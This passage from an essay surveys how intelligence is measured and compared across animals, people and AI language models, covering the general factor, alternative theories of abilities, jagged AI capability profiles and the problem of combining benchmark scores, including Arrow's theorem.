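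The attack on the evolutionary ladder showed that a species' evolutionary position is not a measure of its intelligence. It doesn't rule out ranking species by something researchers have measured, just as we can rank them by weight even though no species is higher on the evolutionary tree than another. Gary Greenberg, replying to Campbell and Hodos, defended a modified ladder of levels of organisation, in which evolution can increase complexity. Anyone who ranks species by intelligence must still show that the measurements support the ranking, and the comparative psychologist Euan Macphail thought they did not.

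In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), Macphail reviewed experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concluded that none had established a difference in general intelligence between any two non-human vertebrate species. Macphail considered humans an exception because they have language. A goldfish may fail a task that a rat passes because the goldfish is less hungry, more frightened, or unable to see the signal well or make the required movement. Macphail called these influences contextual variables and held that experimenters had to rule them out before inferring a difference in intelligence.

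This worry arose in practice with Harlow's favourite task. An animal chooses between two objects, one of which hides food, and after a few tries the experimenter replaces both objects with new ones. An animal that has grasped the rule needs only one try with each new pair to know which to choose. Monkeys learned the rule far better than rats, so the results seemed to fit the ladder. But in 1974 Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz used smells instead of visible objects, and rats learned the rule very well.

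Macphail's hypothesis is treated as the default, and it is hard to refute because a defender can nearly always suggest another contextual variable that nobody has tested. Failure to refute it is therefore weak evidence that it is true, but the hypothesis does show how much work a claim about species differences requires. The same problem arises with AI models, whose scores can rise sharply when someone gives them a better harness.

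### Evidence for a general factor in animals

Researchers can look for general intelligence in animals by giving many individuals several different tests. If those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*, can summarise much of the difference between them. In people, *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in test scores. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the studies that have looked for *g* in animals. They use *g* for a general factor within one species and *G* for one across species.

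| Animals tested | Sample | Share of variation that one factor explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, largest sample | 241 | 38% |
| Mice, battery with control tasks included | 60 | 19%; no general factor |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 48% |
| Border collies | 68 | 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 34% |
| Primate species, from published reports of behaviour | 62 species | 65% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. In a battery of five tasks, one factor must account for at least 20% of the variation, even if the tasks are unrelated. If all the tasks correlate equally, a share of 38% requires an average correlation of just over 0.2. Small samples raise the figure further. With 16 birds and six unrelated tasks, chance alone would typically produce a first factor explaining roughly a third of the variation, about what the robin study found. The mouse result is much more reliable, because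 chance has little effect in a sample of 241.

Mice also provide the best answer to Macphail's worry, at least within one species. In 2006 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 43 mice a set of learning tasks and 21 other tests, including measures of balance, running speed and reactions to stress. The general factor didn't reflect fear, sensory ability or general activity. Mice that scored higher on it tended to explore more, but in later experiments a drug that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning. In 2012 Matzel's laboratory reported that mice with higher scores on the general factor did better on tests of reasoning, such as working out what an unfamiliar item meant by eliminating the familiar ones.

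Results for apes are mixed. One study found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees and estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 53% of the variation in it. Another, with 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, found no single factor in either group. Since a general factor is well established in people, the failure to find one in the children suggests that the tests may have been poor at detecting it.

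Comparisons across species bear more directly on a common scale. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates and found that great apes outperformed all the others. Combining such different experiments should reduce the effect of a handicap that a species has in only one kind of test, but it wouldn't remove a handicap that affects a species in every test, such as clumsy hands or fear of laboratories. The 62-species study drew on reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, extracting hidden food and deception. Its *G* correlated with brain size and with Deaner's ranking. This agreement between two very different methods is the strongest evidence against Macphail that Burkart and colleagues report, though it covers only primates.

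Burkart and colleagues also report failures to find a general factor, including a reanalysis of 99 individuals from seven primate species. They suggest that those species were too similar in general ability for the factor to show, and they note that one factor explains a larger share of the variation when a sample includes more varied species. A figure such as 65% therefore depends on which species were chosen as well as on the abilities of their members.

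Critics accept many of the correlations but dispute what they mean. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, also question ranking species by cognitive ability. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* points out that positive correlations can also arise because supposedly different tasks all depend on the same simple mechanism, such as learning to associate a signal with food. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argue in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* that misapplying such factor methods can lead to false conclusions, and recommend models that still represent the separate abilities.

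Even if the critics are wrong about primates, primate tests can't place a bee on the same scale, let alone a thermostat, because the general factor comes from tasks that every member of the sample can attempt.

### Putting animals and machines on one scale

*Research on Artificial Intelligence Ethics Based on the Evolution of Population Knowledge* (Feng Liu and Yong Shi, 2018) defines seven grades of intelligence intended to cover every kind of system. Grade 0 is for systems that take in information but give none out, and Liu and Shi know of no real example. Stones are in grade 1 because they can't interact with a human tester. Floor-mopping robots and old refrigerators are in grade 2 because they have a controller and memory but can't add to what they know. Smartphones are in grade 3 because people can update their programs or data. Systems in grade 4, such as Google Brain, also share knowledge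 over a network. Human beings are in grade 5, which requires the ability to innovate and to appreciate the value of innovation, and God is in grade 6.

The grades classify systems by their features. They would validly rank systems by intelligence only if the features always came in the same sequence and each new one made a system more intelligent, and neither is true. The table contains no animals, but a honeybee learns where flowers are and tells other bees by dancing, so it could qualify for grade 4, above a computer that has never gone online. A solitary inventor who shares nothing would meet the main requirement of grade 5 but not that of grade 4. A washing machine would rise from grade 2 to grade 3 if its maker added a way to update the software, even if it washed as before.

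Liu and Shi had earlier scored machines and people on the same test. For *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (2015), they gave 50 search engines and 150 people 15 subtests and added up the results, using weights based on the opinions of 20 psychologists. Google scored 26.5, six-year-olds 55.5 and eighteen-year-olds 97. But 13 of Google's points came from accepting the question "1+1=?" as text, speech or a drawing and answering it in text. Current language models can handle most of the tasks on which search engines scored zero in 2014, such as telling a story from a few given words. A crow would score nothing, because it can't understand the questions, whether written or read aloud. For animals, the test therefore measures command of human language, which is the kind of confusion Macphail described.

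*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) starts from Levin's continuum but proposes a profile of each AI agent instead of a single ranking. The profile would show, for example, how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it into a falsehood. These traits mostly describe how a system usually behaves rather than how capable it is, so a stronger model could have a worse profile. As a measurement proposal, it goes further than Liu's grades because it requires repeated testing and checks of reliability and validity, but it covers only artificial agents.

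Signal detection theory could be used to test both animals and machines. It separates how well a subject can tell two things apart from how readily it says yes. A pigeon that pecks at every picture will find all the pictures of trees, but it will peck just as often at the others, so its measured sensitivity is zero. An experimenter could score a bee, a crow and a language model this way, using smells for the bee and text for the model, and a score of zero would mean chance performance for all three. The method doesn't correct for differences in motivation or in how hard the stimuli are for each subject, and each score describes only one discrimination.

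## Whether intelligence is one ability or many

The idea of a general factor comes from tests on people, whom psychologists have given far more kinds of task than anyone has set for mice or ravens. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared the marks of boys at an English preparatory school with their ability to hear small differences in pitch. Boys who ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on the others. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.83 between Classics and French, 0.63 between Classics and music, and 0.40 between music and pitch. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, a positive manifold.

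Factor analysis is a method for finding a hidden quantity that could have produced such a table. A test's loading is its correlation with that quantity. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.96 for Classics, 0.87 for French, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music fit Spearman's figures well. They predict correlations of 0.84 between Classics and French, 0.62 between Classics and music, and 0.44 between music and pitch. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test that the factor accounts for, which is 92% for Classics and 42% for music. The average share over Spearman's six measures is a little over 60%. Spearman called the factor *g* and, according to Science News' *Essence of g*, believed that it tapped into a "mental energy".

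A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most total variation, including variation specific to each test. Factor analysis leaves out the test-specific part, so researchers often report a factor's share of the common variance, which is the variation the tests have in common. This percentage is not comparable to a component's share of the total variance, though people often quote the two side by side.

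The pattern Spearman found is one of the most reliable in psychology. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores, and that *g* predicts job performance, education and health. Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted *g* separately from test batteries built by different people, and the resulting factors correlated above 0.95. Regnault asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, and by that standard mental tests do very well, at least on people.

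### A common factor without a common cause

That agreement shows that *g* is a dependable summary of test scores, but not that one thing in the mind produces them. If four tests all correlate with one another at one third, the first principal component accounts for half of the variation, since (1 + 3 × 1/3) ÷ 4 = 1/2. Half is a typical result for people.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory | Small processes used |
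|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | a, b, c |
| Arithmetic | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | a, d, e |
| Puzzles | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | b, d, f |
| Memory | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | c, e, f |

Spearman would have explained the table by a single cause that accounts for a third of the variation in each test, with the rest peculiar to that test. The last column gives another explanation, in which six small mental processes vary independently from person to person and each test score is the sum of three of them. Any two tests share one of their three processes, so they correlate at exactly one third. No process contributes to more than two tests, so nothing is common to all four. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument in 1916. He held that the mind contains a great many small processes, that each test draws on a sample of them, and that tests correlate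 because their samples overlap.

The abilities could also start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop. The mutualism model of Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) has no general ability. Each ability grows towards its own limit, and growth in one helps the others. Reading well helps a child learn facts, for instance, and knowing more facts makes reading easier. When growth stops, each ability equals its own limit plus a fraction of the level of each of the others. If the limits are independent and equally variable, a fraction of about 12% produces the same table.

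Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is close to Thomson's account but adds that some processes matter far more often than others. Nearly every hard test requires people to hold information in mind and ignore distractions, while knowing words helps only with verbal tests. A weakness in these widely used processes can also limit a person's scores despite other strengths, because a large vocabulary doesn't make up for losing track of the question. This would explain why *g* tends to account for more of the variation among people with low scores than among people with high ones.

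The correlations don't distinguish between these accounts, but other evidence can help. If mutualism is right, a gain in one ability should carry over to others. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported that, among people aged 14 to 25, those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. But attempts to raise general ability by training working memory have mostly improved only the trained tasks and similar ones. These results are hard to reconcile with mutualism unless its effects are weak or take years to build up. They also don't fit well with the idea of a single trainable ability.

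Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity that nearly everyone accepts, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Psychometric *g* is enough to rank people on a test battery, but a scale that extends to other kinds of mind needs more, because the correlations among human abilities may not hold in a system that acquired its abilities differently.

### Thurstone, Carroll and Gardner

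The American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave 56 tests to 240 students and argued in 1938 that the results reflected several primary abilities rather than a single general one. These abilities included verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Thurstone could reach a different answer from Spearman with the same kind of data because correlations don't determine a unique set of factors. Whenever there is more than one factor, an analyst can rotate them into others that fit the data equally well, just as one can describe a place on a map by its distance north and east or north-east and north-west. The sample also made a general factor harder to detect, since students at a good university differ less in general ability than the population does. When Thurstone later tested schoolchildren, the primary abilities correlated with one another,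 and he accepted that a general factor might lie behind them.

The psychologist John Carroll combined the two views in 1993 after reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data. He placed *g* at the top, a small number of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Raymond Cattell had proposed two of the broad abilities: fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which is what a person has learned. They correlate, but fluid reasoning usually declines from early adulthood while knowledge holds up into old age. Cattell's student John Horn took such differences as a reason to reject *g* altogether. Most test makers now use a framework named after all three, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and people who use it can disagree about whether *g* is real.

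Howard Gardner went further in 1983 and proposed seven separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognising kinds of plants, animals and other natural things. His criteria included whether brain damage could destroy an ability while sparing others, whether some people had it to an extraordinary degree, and whether it had a plausible evolutionary history. He didn't derive the list from correlations between test scores.

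The main objection is that several of Gardner's intelligences are not independent. Beth Visser and colleagues (2006) gave 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences, and the linguistic, logical, spatial and naturalist tests loaded substantially on one general factor. Musical and bodily skills were much less closely related to it. Gardner replied that such tests mostly measure skill with language and logic, whatever they are called. His reply is somewhat convincing for the test of understanding others, but it doesn't explain the correlation between verbal and spatial ability, which appears across many differently designed tests. Gardner's theory holds up best for abilities that IQ tests leave out, and whether to call those intelligence is partly a question of definition.

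### Abilities that come apart

Brain damage can show that abilities that go together in most people depend on separate mechanisms. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still repeat a short list of digits but formed almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. A man known as K.F. had the opposite pattern after a motorcycle accident. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet learned and remembered lists of words about as well as other people. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation. Either patient's pattern alone might occur because the lost ability was harder, but that can't explain both.

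Unusual development can produce uneven abilities too. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, often have an IQ of around 55 and struggle to copy a simple pattern with blocks, but talk fluently with a wide vocabulary. Some autistic people with low IQ scores can name the weekday of almost any date or draw a city in detail after seeing it once.

These cases refute the idea that all mental performance comes from one undivided power, but they don't refute *g*, which concerns how abilities vary across a population. A car's brakes and engine can fail separately, yet expensive cars tend to have better brakes and better engines. Thomson's account and process overlap theory predict dissociations, since an injury can destroy one process and spare the rest. Some injuries do have general effects. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2010) studied 80 patients and found that fluid intelligence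 fell in proportion to the amount of damage in certain frontal and parietal regions, while damage elsewhere had little effect.

Molaison's case also shows that an index can miss the loss of an important ability. The operation left him unable to form lasting memories, so he couldn't live alone. His IQ nevertheless remained slightly above average, because the test hardly depended on forming such memories.

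### The same analysis on language models

Researchers have applied the same analysis to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. This factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, with diminishing returns to size. Ilić and Gignac thought the scores reflected achievement, something like crystallised knowledge, more than intelligence.

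Newer studies have also found a dominant first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one in scores published by the firm Artificial Analysis. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used data collected from the same firm in July 2026, including four benchmarks that imitate paid work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025) examined the data behind its capabilities index, which assumes a single axis.

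| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of common variance, the largest of three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of all variance |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About half of all variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |
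| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96, counting each reasoning setting separately | 12 | 79.4% of all variance |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for when to stop extracting them. Zhu describes a study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a more permissive rule than Zhu's. The size of the first factor also depends on how many years the models span. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at nearly everything, so any sample that includes both will show strong correlations. Epoch AI makes this point about its own figures, in which the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79 within a subject category and 0.68 across categories.

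One can try to remove this effect by scoring each model relative to others released at about the same time. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was so large that the true fall could be zero. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) similarly adjusted for model size, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A general factor therefore remains among models of the same age or size, but a good part of the one seen in the raw data reflects progress over time.

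Test scores also show some structure beyond the general factor. Zhu predicted each model's score on one work benchmark from its scores on the other tests. The plain average of those other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. The advantage reversed with another family of statistical methods, which predicted less well overall. Epoch AI's second component, which was only borderline significant, had high weights on tests of operating a computer and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's.

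Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up as models specialise, but the evidence is weak. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onward. With four models, even unrelated tests could easily produce 64%. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. The removal alone forces an average near −0.25, because subtracting an almost evenly weighted sum of five tests leaves scores that must add up to about zero for each model. The negative average is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off between abilities. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated at 0.59 with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic at 0.53 with programming.

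### Why one factor might dominate in AI

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as Spearman's single cause and Thomson's overlapping processes produce the same table of correlations.

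AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. The Claude component is some evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not as exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence, and thinks developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries may be stronger. Even that spending is compatible with wide transfer between tasks.

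A cleaner test would check whether models with high general scores also do well on an unusual ability that developers had not trained. Epoch AI considers this difficult because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on, and because benchmarks on which the best models fail attract more attention than those on which they succeed.

The answer affects forecasts more than rankings. In a deep world, progress on measured tasks is a reason to expect progress on unmeasured ones, but in a contingent world, an ability that nobody is paying to improve may stay the same while the general score rises.

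### The jagged profile

A model has a jagged profile when it performs very well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find no harder. The term comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, described in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). AI greatly improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues contrasted AI's successes in research mathematics, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with failures on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of the 18 models they tested got 96 to 98% of the elementary questions right in a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every repetition and close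 variant of a question right. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested vision alone, with 2,876 questions that three people had each independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6% of them at least once in three attempts. It scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart but only 27.5% on counting.

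Neither result shows how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered, and Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. Many of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* also reflect inconsistency rather than missing capability, since the five best models solved every group of related questions at least once. The counting results are better evidence of missing capability, because even the best model failed most of those questions three times in a row.

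Jaggedness also appears in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's AI research and describes their performance as uneven. A manager deciding which tasks to give the agents couldn't see that unevenness in a single success rate for "AI research".

### People's axis and the models' axis

Lewis explains the jagged profile by how general factors arise. People have broadly similar brains, and language models are broadly similar to one another, so each group can be ranked along one axis from less able to more able. The two axes need not point in the same direction, and Lewis thinks they correlate poorly. Human ability is the usual frame of reference, but it isn't neutral. To illustrate this, Lewis imagines a bat scientist who reports that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar.

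Part of the reason is that a factor summarises differences within a group, so an ability that everyone in the group shares has almost no effect on it. Nearly all adults can count a few mugs, and a test on which everyone scores full marks can't correlate with anything. Intelligence tests therefore leave out most of what people do effortlessly, and a machine's high score on them is weak evidence that it can do those things. Similarly, ordinary language models all know facts from a vast range of fields, which would be extraordinary in a person but does little to distinguish current models from one another.

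Test makers also deliberately make human ability profiles look more even by avoiding questions that depend on specialised knowledge, a particular language or a physical ability that some people lack. Lewis expects that giving IQ tests to models, or AI benchmarks to people, would still produce a general factor, but a much weaker one.

*M3GIA* (2024) fitted a Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, with five broad abilities under one general factor, to people's scores on 18 kinds of question. Its general score therefore weights each ability by how it varies among people, which gives no evidence that the weights suit a machine. *Position* (2025) illustrates the problem with a personality questionnaire item meant to measure open-mindedness. For the language model in its example, that trait accounted for only about 6% of the variation in answers, so the item could not measure the model's open-mindedness.

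*HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of a text task and a language. Models tended to do well on the same tasks as people, with a rank correlation of 0.52, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.57 for individual models. The match was only partial, even though one would expect models and people to be most alike on text tasks. This supports Lewis's claim that the axes differ, but the evidence is too narrow to show how much they differ over the full range of abilities.

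Putting people and models into one sample would not solve the problem, because the first factor would depend on how many of each the researcher included and on which models, just as the 65% figure for primates depended on the choice of species. That factor might mostly separate people from machines, and it would be odd to call that difference intelligence.

### Abilities that grow at different rates

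AI models can show a strong general factor even as their ability profiles become more jagged, because correlation doesn't depend on how fast each ability improves. Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 on one ability and 10, 40 and 70 on another, and people average 50 on both. The two abilities correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains all the variation. But the gap between a model's two scores grows from 0 to 40 points, and the third model is 20 points below the human average on the first ability and 20 points above it on the second.

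In Krakauer's data, AI models' scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on a broad test of knowledge and by 34 a year on competition mathematics. These figures partly reflect how hard each test was and how close models already were to full marks, so they don't measure how fast the two abilities really grew. Still, a forecaster can't use a general score to predict when AI will reach human level on a given ability, and there is no reason to expect all abilities to reach it at the same time.

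While every ability keeps rising, later models are as good as or better than much earlier ones at everything, so they rank higher however the abilities are weighted. This is often not true of models released close together. In HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher overall than Qwen-3.8-Max, by 65.6% to 63.9%, but Qwen was better at reading text in images, by 62.7% to 58.0%. Someone who wants to digitise old letters would rank Qwen higher despite its lower overall score.

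## Combining separate abilities into one number

One system dominates another when it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Ranking by dominance is uncontroversial because the dominant system comes out ahead whatever positive weight people give each ability. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Qwen-3.8-Max dominates the other at vision, so someone has to decide how much reading text in images counts to rank the two overall.

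One system dominates another when it is ahead on every ability, and this becomes rare as the number of abilities grows. Pick two systems at random, and suppose that the abilities are independent and the systems never tie. Each system is ahead on any one ability with probability 1/2, so it is ahead on all k abilities with probability (1/2)^k. Either system could be the dominant one, so the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k). That is 1 in 2 for two abilities, 1 in 16 for five, and 1 in 512, or about 0.2%, for ten. Real abilities correlate, which makes dominance more common. If every two abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the chance for ten abilities would be 2 in 11, or about 18%, which would still leave more than four in five pairs unranked.

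### How the rule decides the winner

Ranking most pairs of systems requires a rule for combining their scores, and the choice of rule can change which system ranks higher. If system A scores 90 and 40 on two abilities and system B scores 60 and 65, A has the higher arithmetic mean, but B has the higher geometric mean (here, the square root of the product of the two scores) and the higher minimum.

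| Rule | Original scores | Second score doubled | 100 added to every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | A, 65 to 62.5 | B, 95 to 85 | A, 165 to 162.5 |
| Geometric mean | B, 62.4 to 60 | B, 88.3 to 84.9 | A, 163.1 to 162.5 |
| Minimum | B, 60 to 40 | A, 80 to 60 | B, 160 to 140 |

Each rule fits a different view of how abilities work together. Suppose the scores are the percentages of office tasks that a system can handle. If half the tasks need only the first ability and half need only the second, A completes 65% of them and B 62.5%. Strength in one ability compensates for weakness in the other, as the arithmetic mean assumes. If every task needs both abilities in turn, such as reading a scanned invoice and then working out the tax, the chances of success multiply. A completes 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, and B completes 0.6 × 0.65, or 39%. The geometric mean always ranks systems in the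 same order as this product. If instead the scores are levels of ability and every task requires at least level 50 in both, the weaker ability determines whether a system can do the work. Only B can, so the minimum is the right guide.

Weights matter as much as the type of average. With an arithmetic mean, A scores higher only if the first ability gets more than 5/11 of the weight, or about 45%. Equal weights, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used for an AGI score in 2025, are as much a choice as weights of 40% and 60%.

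The last two columns of the table show that changing how the tests are scored can reverse the order without any change in the systems. Doubling the second score, as a tester might do by marking out of 200, makes B win by the arithmetic mean and A by the minimum. The arithmetic mean is valid only if a point on one test is worth a fixed amount on the other. The minimum requires that a given score represent the same level of ability on both tests. Doubling one test's scores can't change the order by the geometric mean, because it doubles the product of each system's scores. But the geometric mean requires each scale to have a true zero. Adding 100 to every score moves the zero and makes A the winner.

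Benchmark designers rarely discuss these conditions. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) say in *Vote'n'Rank* that benchmarks generally rank systems by mean score, following "unspoken utilitarian principles", and that this may have created an illusion of progress. A few unusual tasks can dominate the mean, which also gives easy and hard questions equal weight.

### When only the order is known

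Nobody has shown that a point on one AI benchmark is worth a fixed number of points on another. A cautious evaluator might therefore ignore the size of the scores and use only the order of the systems on each criterion. The simplest way to combine these orders is a majority vote, in which one model ranks above another if it is ahead on more criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects, and its results include a comparison of three older models in formal logic.

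| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity of answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A majority vote across these three criteria forms a cycle, so it gives no ranking. Gordienko and colleagues searched through models and criteria and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

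Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude. Llama-2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Adding a single model reversed the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

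The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule of this kind can avoid every such fault. Arrow was writing about voters and social choices, but the mathematics is the same if abilities replace voters and AI systems replace the choices. Arrow's conditions then become:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a complete and consistent order, whatever the orders on the separate abilities are.
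- Weak Pareto: a system that is ahead of another on every ability ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two systems depends only on how those two compare on each ability.
- Non-dictatorship: no single ability always settles the overall order.

If there are at least three systems and two abilities, no rule that uses only ranks can meet all four conditions. For two abilities, suppose system X is ahead of Y on reasoning, Y is ahead of X on memory, and the rule puts X first. Now take a case where the order is X, Y, Z on reasoning and Y, Z, X on memory. X must still rank above Y, because they compare as before on both abilities. Y must rank above Z, because it is ahead on both. So X ranks above Z, although Z is ahead on memory. By independence, reasoning must then outweigh memory whenever the two abilities order X and Z differently. Similar steps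 extend this to every pair, so reasoning is a dictator. If the rule puts Y first, memory becomes the dictator in the same way. A tie between X and Y is impossible, because X would still rank above Z, which would make reasoning a dictator and contradict the tie.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to scientists who choose between theories by their accuracy, simplicity and other virtues. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that there are many acceptable ways to weigh these virtues and no neutral basis for choosing one. Arrow's theorem seems to imply that there is no acceptable way to weigh them.

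### What an evaluator can give up

Evaluators have to drop at least one of Arrow's assumptions. Hardly anyone would drop weak Pareto, because it only requires that a model that is better at every ability rank higher. Accepting a dictator, meaning one ability that decides the ranking whenever models differ on it, is more reasonable than it sounds. Many Olympic medal tables rank countries by gold medals and use silver only to break ties. An evaluator could rank models by reasoning and break ties by memory, but then even a huge advantage in memory could not make up for a tiny deficit in reasoning.

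Dropping independence allows an evaluator to average ranks, but a developer might then move its model past a rival's by releasing a third, weaker one. How often this matters depends on the number of criteria. *Better than Average* (2021) uses a different rule, based on pairwise comparisons, in which each test question is a voter. It reports no such reversal among real systems when there were more than 10 questions.

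Evaluators can also drop the requirement that a rule handle every possible combination of rankings. Michael Morreau objected to Okasha's use of this requirement, arguing that the criteria in Kuhn's examples can rank rival theories in only a few ways. His objection is weaker for AI, because an index has to rank models that nobody has built yet.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in actual scores that help avoid cycles. In one pattern, models can be lined up, say from small to large, so that each criterion has a best point on the line and scores fall on either side of it. Majority votes then can't produce cycles if the number of criteria is odd. Across all their combinations of models, criteria and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random orders. The order was practically always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but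 only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy plus speed and brevity. In a different collection, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent order. Agreement between the accuracy measures helps, and a strong general factor would help in the same way, since abilities that rank the systems in nearly the same order rarely produce cycles.

Another option is to leave some pairs unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) does this for optimizers, which are algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem. When there is no overall winner, Gordienko and colleagues suggest a shortlist made up of the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group.

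Okasha prefers to drop the restriction to ranks, following the economist Amartya Sen. Knowing how far apart the systems are on each ability isn't enough, because the evaluator also needs a way to compare gains on different abilities. If the scales have a true zero and no negative scores, the evaluator can compare percentage changes. Going from A to B lowers the first score by a third but raises the second by 62.5%. Since 2/3 × 1.625 is about 1.08, B has the higher geometric mean. Okasha's example of a successful rule is Bayesian statistics, which ranks hypotheses by multiplying how plausible each was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence.

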